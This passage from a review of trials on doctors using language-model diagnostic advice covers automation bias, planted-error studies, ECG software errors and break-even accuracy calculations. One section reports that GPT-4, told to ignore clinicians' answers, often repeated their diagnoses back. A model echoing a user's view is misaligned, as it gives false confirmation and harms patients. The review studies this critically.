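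A kidney disease trial provides values for most of the terms in this formula. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists, on up to ten difficult cases. Top-3 accuracy was 37.2% for participants without AI, 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

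In the assisted group, participants gave 178 wrong first answers in cases where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of them (48%) and left the other 93 wrong. The published confidence intervals imply that this group gave about 268 answers, of which about 68 were right at first. Adding the 85 corrections gives about 153 right answers, or 57%, which is very close to the published score.

If participants had accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one, they would have scored about 92%, well above GPT-5's score alone. But doctors don't know in advance which suggestions are correct. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews in which physicians judged a chatbot's output against their own reasoning. This habit helps doctors reject bad advice, but it also leads them to reject good advice that conflicts with a mistaken first impression.

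The assisted group's first answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the group without AI, perhaps because the assisted group knew help was coming and tried less hard. Because they started lower, their 32-point improvement from first answer to last overstates the benefit. The 20-point difference between the randomised groups is a better estimate.

A doctor can also outscore the tool by knowing things it doesn't, as the two cardiologists who used HeartAgent did.

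### Training doctors to use the model

Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians to prompt a model might help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 60 physicians in Pakistan who had already had such training. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, the course took 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians access to GPT-4o. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 completed the study.

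Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on a reasoning scale, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Its help therefore closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the model, compared with about 12% in the American trial.

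Training alone can't explain this difference, because both groups had it. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists at least ten hours of training as a requirement for joining. The trial therefore shows that access to GPT-4o helped trained physicians, but not whether untrained physicians would have gained less. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the model and choose at random who gets the training.

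The physicians in Pakistan also had far more room to improve. Their unaided score was about 30 points lower than the Americans', though differences in cases or marking may account for some of the gap. If the two scales are comparable, GPT-4o raised their score to roughly that of unaided American physicians.

The kidney trial provides some evidence that training isn't essential. About 40% of its assisted group had never used a language model. The researchers found no clear sign that frequent users benefited more, although the trial was too small to rule this out. The group didn't need to write prompts because the researchers had prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance. A hospital might get some of the benefit of training by building a good prompt into its software.

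Training may matter more for recognising bad advice. Qazi told LUMS that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. An example of a warning sign would be a missing pulse in one arm in a patient with chest pain.

### Consulting the AI first or second

Everett and colleagues tested a different explanation, that a plain chatbot is a poor way to deliver advice. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the clinician's and comment on the disagreements. Seventy clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, used this system between December 2024 and January 2025. One group pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted in the case with their answers, and then decided whether to revise them.

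| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's advice | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first and consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Clinicians who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the score for the first answers of clinicians who answered on their own before consulting the AI. Some of their 7-point improvement may therefore come from looking at the case a second time, as in the 2024 AMIE study. They may also have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise, but this probably had little effect, because 75% is close to the unaided score in the 2024 trial.

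The difference between the two orders was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't show which is better overall. But clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would most directly affect a patient. This was one of several comparisons, and the result needs to be replicated.

Advice also did some harm. Among clinicians who consulted the AI second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.)

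For anyone designing such a tool, the most useful finding is that GPT-4 did not always ignore the clinician's answers when making its own analysis, although it was instructed to. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it received them first, and 3% of the time when it did not. A doctor who suspects a heart attack and gets a list headed by heart attack may take this as confirmation, when the model has partly repeated the doctor's own suspicion.

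In principle, software can fix this by sending the case to the model without the doctor's opinion, storing the model's answer, and then comparing it with the doctor's.

Everett and colleagues credit their gains to the design of the system, which gave the model the whole case and showed the clinician a complete answer. Physicians in the 2024 trial could type in as much or as little as they liked. This difference may explain much of the improvement, but Everett's clinicians were also more used to AI and received a live demonstration of the tool. None of them used an ordinary chatbot, so a trial that includes a plain-chatbot group would be needed to confirm the explanation.

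### How the model presents its answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of presenting a model's advice to doctors. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

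| Form of advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

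(The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from those where it was wrong. For the list, the column refers to its first diagnosis.)

This result is a problem for tools that produce a differential diagnosis, because their natural output is a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives radiologists something to check, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from thinking of a sixth. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the lists were slightly longer than the reasoning.

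However, the quality of the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in four when it wrote out its reasoning. The wrong answers in the lists may also have been more tempting.

The researchers tried to separate the form of the advice from its quality in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with reasoning. But when they kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with reasoning and 96% with a list. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably used only eight cases. The scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps a radiologist reject a wrong answer.

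As with ECG-LLM, a convincing explanation may itself be misleading. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Advice during a consultation

Doctors have to ask for information in a consultation, whereas a vignette gives them and the model all of it at once. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified conditions correctly 95% of the time when researchers gave them complete scenarios, but less than 35% of the time when people presented the scenarios in conversation. Doctors would probably describe a case better than these participants, but they can still fail to ask an important question.

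Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses and questions while the physician was still talking to the patient. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. For each consultation, the software randomly selected whether to show the physician the assistant's suggestions. The assistant used separate calls to GPT-4o and a smaller model, and had access to a library of clinical guidelines. Its only input from each consultation was the conversation.

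After adjustment, physicians included the right disease among their three final diagnoses in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The accuracy of their first diagnosis rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but that increase could be due to chance. Consultations took 11% longer with the assistant.

The unassisted physicians couldn't consult any outside source, even a textbook. The researchers set this rule to isolate the assistant's effect, so the trial can't show whether the assistant is better than a quick search. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

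To look for over-reliance, Cusacovich and colleagues also had the assistant generate suggestions during the unassisted consultations, but hid them from the physicians. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. The 40% is an estimate of how often physicians would have made the same mistake anyway, since a wrong answer that seems plausible to a doctor can also be a model's leading suggestion. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, but it suggests that seeing a wrong suggestion caused about eight extra errors in 140 assisted consultations.

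The assistant seemed to help with difficult cases and do slight harm with easy ones, as accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. Much of this pattern could come from how the researchers ranked the cases. They used how often unassisted physicians got each case right, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If all 40 cases were equally hard, with a 65% chance of a correct diagnosis, about 11 would still have three correct diagnoses out of three and look easy. Accuracy on those cases could not rise with the assistant, but it could fall. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis. To test it, they would need to rate the difficulty of the cases using different physicians.

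### A tool that saved time

A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, found no gain in physicians' diagnostic accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three short cases of rheumatic disease. About a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. According to the registry entry at Syfrah, the main outcome was whether the physician's top diagnosis exactly matched the correct one.

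Physicians using Prof. Valmed diagnosed 33.3% of cases correctly, compared with 35.0% for those using their usual resources. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so it could add little to physicians' accuracy. Physicians using the tool included the right disease among their three suggestions more often (49.2% against 39.2%), but this difference could be due to chance. The clear benefit was speed, as cases took an average of 94 seconds with the tool and 206 seconds without it.

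With the tool, the assisted physicians' accuracy increased from 22% to 33%, and their average confidence from 39% to 57%. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so they became more overconfident. A doctor who feels sure after 94 seconds may also stop considering other diagnoses sooner.

Three cases are too few to judge a tool. An earlier rheumatology trial that also involved Knitza shows how much the choice of cases and participants can matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues randomised 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, 85% of the assisted students and none of the unassisted students were right.

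### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Cases | What the comparison group could use | Main score | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Written | References and web search | 19-point reasoning scale | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written | References and web search | Similar reasoning scale | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | Written | References and web search | 19-point reasoning scale | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
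| Spitzer and colleagues | Short text and scans | No AI; some used the internet | Correct diagnosis | Baseline | 2.5 to 12.2 points higher | 65–80% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated consultations | Nothing | Right disease in top three | 62% | 75% | No clear difference from the physicians |
| Prof. Valmed, in MedPage Today | Written | Usual resources | Correct top diagnosis | 35% | 33% | 33% |
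| Bentegeac and colleagues | Written, with images and tests | No competing resources | Right disease in top three | 37% | 58% | 77% |

How much a model appears to help depends on what doctors without it are allowed to use. Physicians' accuracy rose from 22% on their first answers to 33% with Prof. Valmed, but physicians with their usual resources reached 35%. The gains in the consultation and kidney trials might also have been smaller if the unassisted doctors could have looked things up. A hospital should therefore ask how much a tool adds to the references its doctors can already use.

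A model may help doctors more with listing the right disease than with ranking it first. In the consultation and rheumatology trials, the estimated gain was larger for having the correct diagnosis in the top three than for ranking it first, though the difference could be due to chance. For aortic dissection, having the disease on the list may be enough, because it can lead the doctor to order the right scan.

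Results can vary by task even with the same model. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on five cases about treatment and testing decisions. Scores rose by 6.5 percentage points with GPT-4, and each case took about two minutes longer, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Similarly, the judges in the AMIE trial preferred the assisted management plans but had no clear preference on diagnosis.

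### What probably applies to cardiology

Doctors using a model don't automatically match the score the model gets alone, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to cardiology. It held for generalists in two countries, for radiologists and for a group made up mostly of nephrologists, so specialist knowledge evidently doesn't solve the problem. A cardiologist has the same difficulty judging whether a model's unexpected suggestion is correct. A vendor's score for the model alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a cardiology department will diagnose with it.

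Doctors probably benefit more from a model when they know less about the condition. A cardiologist reading a typical ST-elevation ECG has little to gain, but a general physician facing possible amyloidosis has more to gain, as may any doctor in a hospital without specialists. Cardiologists are unlikely to see the 27-point gain found in Pakistan because they would start much closer to the model's level.

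The model's tendency to repeat the doctor's opinion should also appear in cardiac cases, because it comes from the text the model is given. Cardiac records often contain earlier opinions, such as a triage note that reads "probable heart attack" or a scan request that mentions only pulmonary embolism. A department could test its tool by running the same case with and without such an opinion and checking whether including it removes aortic dissection from the list of diagnoses.

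The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker. Showing the reasoning makes sense in cardiology, where a clinician can check a claim such as "right ventricular wall thickness is normal" against the echocardiogram. But a tool that gives reasons for a single diagnosis could omit a dangerous alternative, and doctors need to consider several diagnoses when a patient has chest pain. A possible compromise is a short list of diseases with the evidence for and against each, including findings that none of them explains. None of these trials compared that format with the others.

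The time savings probably won't carry over to cardiology practice. The physicians who used Prof. Valmed read brief descriptions, whereas cardiologists will need more time to check a model's claims against ECG traces, echocardiograms and years of notes. The consultation assistant also made visits longer.

None of the trials provides much direct evidence about heart disease. Only 30 of the 260 simulated consultations involved a cardiovascular or vascular condition, and the radiology sample included eight specialists in chest and heart imaging. No trial measured how often doctors failed to consider a disease that could kill within hours. Doctors are likely to over-rely on models in cardiology too, but how often will depend on how plausible the wrong suggestions are. Researchers can control that plausibility only by planting the errors themselves.

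## What wrong suggestions do to clinicians' diagnoses

ECG machines have printed computerised diagnoses for more than 30 years, and doctors have accepted some of the wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no prompt.

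*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows an ECG whose automatic reading could lead to errors of both commission and omission. The patient, a 70-year-old woman, had atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating regularly and clots can form inside them. The machine reported a normal underlying rhythm with delayed conduction between the upper and lower chambers. A doctor who believed this reading might investigate a conduction problem she did not have (commission) and not prescribe the anticoagulant that could prevent a stroke (omission).

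When a patient has a torn aorta (aortic dissection), a language model could cause an error of commission by ranking pulmonary embolism first, leading the doctor to give anticoagulants. It could cause an error of omission by leaving dissection off its list. Errors of omission are hard to count because the incomplete list does harm only if the doctor would have thought of dissection without it.

### False readings of atrial fibrillation

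Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation but make bleeding more likely, so a patient who takes them because of a false reading has a higher risk of bleeding and no benefit.

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 1,085 patients whose ECGs the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. At least one label was wrong for 382 of them. The doctor who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error in 92 of these patients (24%), and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm. Doctors gave 43 patients a mistaken final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. A later normal ECG can't disprove that diagnosis, so the mistake may stay in the patient's record for years.

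Doctors in Swedish primary care caught fewer of the errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined 988 patients whose ECG printouts listed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that also calls for anticoagulants. The printout was wrong for 89 of them, most often because extra heartbeats made the rhythm irregular. Medical records showed the doctor's own interpretation in 77 of these cases, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the wrong reading. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need.

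Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the twelve patients, but the group is too small for that to be reassuring. At the rate they cite, 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, twelve patients would have about one every two to three years. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, and all nine patients got the right diagnosis. That is encouraging, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion probably already has doubts.

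Both studies started from ECGs that the software had labelled abnormal, so they could find only errors of commission. Neither study would have included a patient whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed.

It is also unclear how many of these mistakes the software caused, because a family doctor reading the same trace alone might also confuse extra beats with atrial fibrillation. In a 2019 study of 24,123 consecutive ECGs, when the conventional software was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the final reading after a physician's review was right only 62% of the time. Smith, who writes a blog about ECGs, takes this as evidence that the software's reading made the physicians less accurate. That may be true, but ECGs that are hard for software may also be hard for people.

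To separate the two explanations, researchers need doctors to read the same ECGs with and without the computer's answer. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that did this with residents in internal medicine:

| Computer's reading | Residents right when they saw it | Residents right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 53% |
| Wrong | 48% | 57% |

Residents who saw a wrong computer reading misread 52% of those ECGs, but they would have misread 43% without it. The computer's advice therefore accounts for about 9 of the 52 percentage points. Without the comparison in the right-hand column, researchers could have attributed all 52 to the computer.

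Two papers on trainee specialists report a much larger effect. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties read 100 ECGs with no suggested diagnosis, with one suggestion that was wrong half the time, and with four suggestions, one of which was right. Suggestions improved accuracy overall, but accuracy fell substantially when the only suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) reports that a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 43% for the cardiology fellows and 59% for the others. It analyses 9,000 readings, the number 30 fellows would produce by reading 100 ECGs in three conditions, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

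The source of the errors may explain why the fellows' accuracy fell so much further than the residents'. Tsai's residents saw the software's own mistakes, which tend to occur on difficult ECGs. The fellows saw mistakes that researchers had invented, which could appear on easy ECGs that almost every fellow would have read correctly alone. Planted errors may therefore do more harm than a tool's own errors would.

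After the fellows had seen a wrong suggestion, their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right, so a department can't rely on doctors to notice when they have been misled.

### Why the rate of changes is not enough

Hospitals often record how many automated readings their doctors change, which makes the change rate a convenient measure of reliance. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians at a Los Angeles hospital changed 31.3% of the automated reports for 159,630 ECGs between 2011 and 2023.

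The rate at which doctors change the software's ECG readings doesn't show whether their final reports are correct. Suppose the software reads 1,000 ECGs and gets 700 right. If one doctor corrects the 300 wrong readings, all 1,000 final reports are correct. If another changes 300 right readings to wrong ones and leaves the rest alone, only 400 are correct. Both doctors changed 30% of the readings. Distinguishing between them requires an independent check of the correct readings, which Chiu and colleagues did not do. They also counted any difference in the text as a change, so rewording a sentence counted the same as removing a diagnosis of heart attack.

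Some of the edits look like real corrections. Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart) from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. The finding they added most often was a prolonged QT interval, a sign of slow electrical recovery that can precede a dangerous heart rhythm.

Trends in the change rate are just as ambiguous. The rate fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023, when the hospital was using newer software. Either better software or doctors who had stopped checking could explain the decline. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, compared with 42% for those with 16 to 23 years. The junior physicians may have let errors through, or their seniors may have made more unnecessary edits. Eight physicians also supplied half of the ECGs in the analysis, so the overall rate depends heavily on a few people's habits.

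Kraik and colleagues checked a machine's printed ECG interpretations against an independent reference. Trained students read the ECGs of 526 patients in Poland, and two cardiologists who had not seen the printouts verified the students' readings. About 39% of the printouts were wrong. (The paper gives both 193 and 208 as the number of wrong printouts; 39% matches the second.) The machine missed signs of reduced blood supply or an old heart attack in 43 patients and falsely reported them in 31. It was wrong for 46% of patients aged 60 or over and 32% of younger patients.

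The 39% includes both minor and serious errors, and it comes from a different make of machine than the one in Los Angeles. Subtracting 31% from 39% therefore doesn't give the share of errors that doctors miss. The Polish study measured how often the software was wrong, but no clinician made a decision from its printouts. In Los Angeles, the study measured how often clinicians made edits, without establishing which readings were wrong. Measuring reliance requires knowing, for the same patient, whether the reading was wrong and whether the clinician changed it.

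### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, also tested what happens when a language model's advice is wrong. Their study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes in summer 2025. As in the earlier trial, all had completed 20 hours of AI training.

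Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The registry entry describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Physicians in both groups could use ordinary references and were free to ignore GPT-4o. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

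| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group's averages include three cases with unaltered advice, so they understate the effect of a planted error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group's top diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the altered cases, because the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%. The same calculation with the adjusted difference gives 54%.

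Either figure could still be too high for a physician who read the wrong advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest couldn't have been misled by its errors. But the 62% could also be too low, because a physician who spotted one planted error may have distrusted good advice in the next case. The score on the unaltered cases would then have been lower than the assumed 90.5%, and the score on the altered ones higher than 62%.

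The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better with none. In Qazi's earlier trial, physicians without a model scored 43% on a similar reasoning scale, while physicians in this trial scored 73% with AI errors in half their cases. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison proves little, but it shows why the missing group matters. Neither trial can show what the training achieved, since everybody had it.

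Jabbour's team first measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. Systematically biased predictions from an AI model then lowered it below that baseline, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, at least when the tool is wrong in a consistent way.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the trial tested how physicians respond to a mistake, and a better model does not necessarily improve that. Physicians who have seen hundreds of correct answers may check the next one less carefully than those who find that half the answers are wrong.

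### Trusting advice by the right amount

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from a colleague would also mislead a doctor. They see the goal as calibrated trust, in which doctors rely on advice as much as it deserves.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* tested how radiologists, internists and emergency physicians responded to advice on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians in all three groups, whichever label it carried. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency to accept advice when a case is uncertain.

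The comparison with a colleague explains why doctors go wrong, but it doesn't make a tool's errors less harmful, because the two differ in more than the label. A doctor consults a colleague about a few difficult patients and learns over time what that person is good at. A tool may advise on every patient in the hospital, and if it tends to overlook dissection in people without typical pain, it will do so for every doctor who uses it.

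Calibrating trust is also hard, because a doctor who knows that a tool is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient. The doctor needs some sign that a particular answer is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one such sign. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

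Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to agree with the mistakes. But a misleading case can cause natural errors in several models at once, and the light would then be green. In an early example from *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 checked a meningitis treatment plan written by GPT-3.5 and approved it despite two dangerous recommendations. Both models came from the same company and are long out of date, so current models from different companies may catch far more.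 A hospital that wants a warning light should test it on the tool's own errors.

Doctors may not learn from experience which advice to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second. Physicians had the information to discover that the classifications were wrong, but they continued to trust them. In the second experiment, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

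### Mammograms: wrong flags and missing flags

The best-known measurements of both kinds of error come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

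Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly after a correct suggestion and 46% after a wrong one, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Experience helped them resist wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of their ratings wrong. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and were wrong much more often than those of a tool in clinical use would be. Like Qazi's trial, the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion.

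A smaller study in the same review measured errors of omission, in which readers miss a cancer that the AI hasn't marked. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to routine screening. Still, clinicians could miss aortic dissection in the same way if a language model leaves it off its list.

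AI can still help overall. In the MASAI trial of 105,934 Swedish women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. A tool can increase the total number of cancers readers find even if it leads them to overlook the ones it misses, provided it helps them find enough others.

### Measuring reliance

A hospital can measure reliance by recording each clinician's diagnosis before and after they see the model's advice, then analysing the cases with right and wrong advice separately. A differential diagnosis that leaves out the patient's disease counts as wrong advice.

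| First diagnosis | Advice | Appropriate response | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Change to the right diagnosis | Keeping the wrong one (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the first diagnosis | Switching to the wrong one (over-reliance) |
| Right | Right | Keep the first diagnosis | Switching away from it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Look for another diagnosis | Settling on either wrong one |

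The second row is the hardest to fill. If a good tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 patients yield only 50 wrong answers, and the clinician's first diagnosis will also be wrong in some of those cases. Researchers therefore insert errors deliberately. Ideally, they would choose errors the tool has made on similar patients.

Recording a first diagnosis doesn't work if clinicians see the advice before they have formed an opinion. The software can instead withhold the advice in randomly selected cases for comparison, as Cusacovich and colleagues did.

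These records also show how good a tool has to be before it helps. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* the clinicians' accuracy after right advice and *w* their accuracy after wrong advice:

Assisted accuracy = m·r + (1 − m)·w

If *u* is the clinicians' accuracy without the tool, they break even when these are equal:

m = (u − w) / (r − w)

Qazi's trial gives *r* = 0.905 and, on the assumption that both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, *w* ≈ 0.617. It did not measure *u*, so 0.80 is purely an illustration:

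m = (0.80 − 0.617) / (0.905 − 0.617) ≈ 0.64

With these numbers, a model that is right in more than 64% of cases would improve the physicians' average accuracy, and a worse one would reduce it. The answer depends heavily on how good the clinicians are already:

| Clinicians' accuracy without the tool | Model accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% |

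The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the table uses the same *r* and *w* for everyone. Clinicians who are right 90% of the time without the tool would probably be better at rejecting bad advice. Still, a tool that helps a general physician could make a specialist slightly less accurate, and a hospital can't learn this from the tool's accuracy alone.

The formula also uses one value of *u* for every case, although clinicians may find the cases that the model gets wrong unusually hard. Tsai's trial allows a better calculation because it measured unaided accuracy separately for ECGs that the software read correctly and those it read incorrectly. A correct reading raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by 9, so they would break even when 15*m* = 9(1 − *m*), or *m* = 0.375. Software that was right only 38% of the time could have helped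 them on average if they had kept responding to it in the same way, but they probably would have started to ignore it after noticing so many errors.

### How a better average can hide fatal misses

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, well above the break-even point of 64%. With the same values of *r* and *w*, doctors would be right in 87.6% of cases with the model and 80% without it. In an emergency department that sees 9,800 patients with chest pain, doctors would make about 750 more correct diagnoses.

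About ten of those patients would have an acute aortic syndrome, at the rate of one in 980. In the study by Schönbeck and colleagues, Swedish doctors recognised 82 of 98 such patients, or about eight in ten. If the model never lists dissection, *m* is zero for these ten patients and the formula reduces to *w*. If doctors who see a list without dissection recognise only half of the cases, they will find five instead of eight.

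Three more patients with a torn aorta would be sent home from the emergency department or treated for the wrong disease. This would lower average accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, too little for any trial to detect among 750 improvements. Many of those improvements might also matter much less than the missed aortic tears, such as correctly diagnosing harmless chest-wall pain.

A hospital therefore needs *m*, *r* and *w* for each disease that can kill quickly, as well as for all patients together. For dissection, *m* is the model's sensitivity, and *w* is the share of cases that doctors still recognise when the model does not list it. A department can raise *w* without changing the model, for example by having doctors apply the points rule for suspected aortic syndrome to every patient with chest pain, whatever the model suggests.

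If a model lists dissection for too many patients who don't have it, doctors may learn to ignore the suggestion, which would lower *r*.

### Loss of skill

Break-even calculations treat clinicians' unaided accuracy as fixed, but it could fall if they use a tool for years. *Ontological deskilling* gives one explanation, that skills weaken when doctors hand over a task and practise it less. Trainees may lose more, because they need repetition and correction to learn the skill in the first place.

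There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians perform worse without AI after they start using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in July and August 2026 and identified one study that measured this. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

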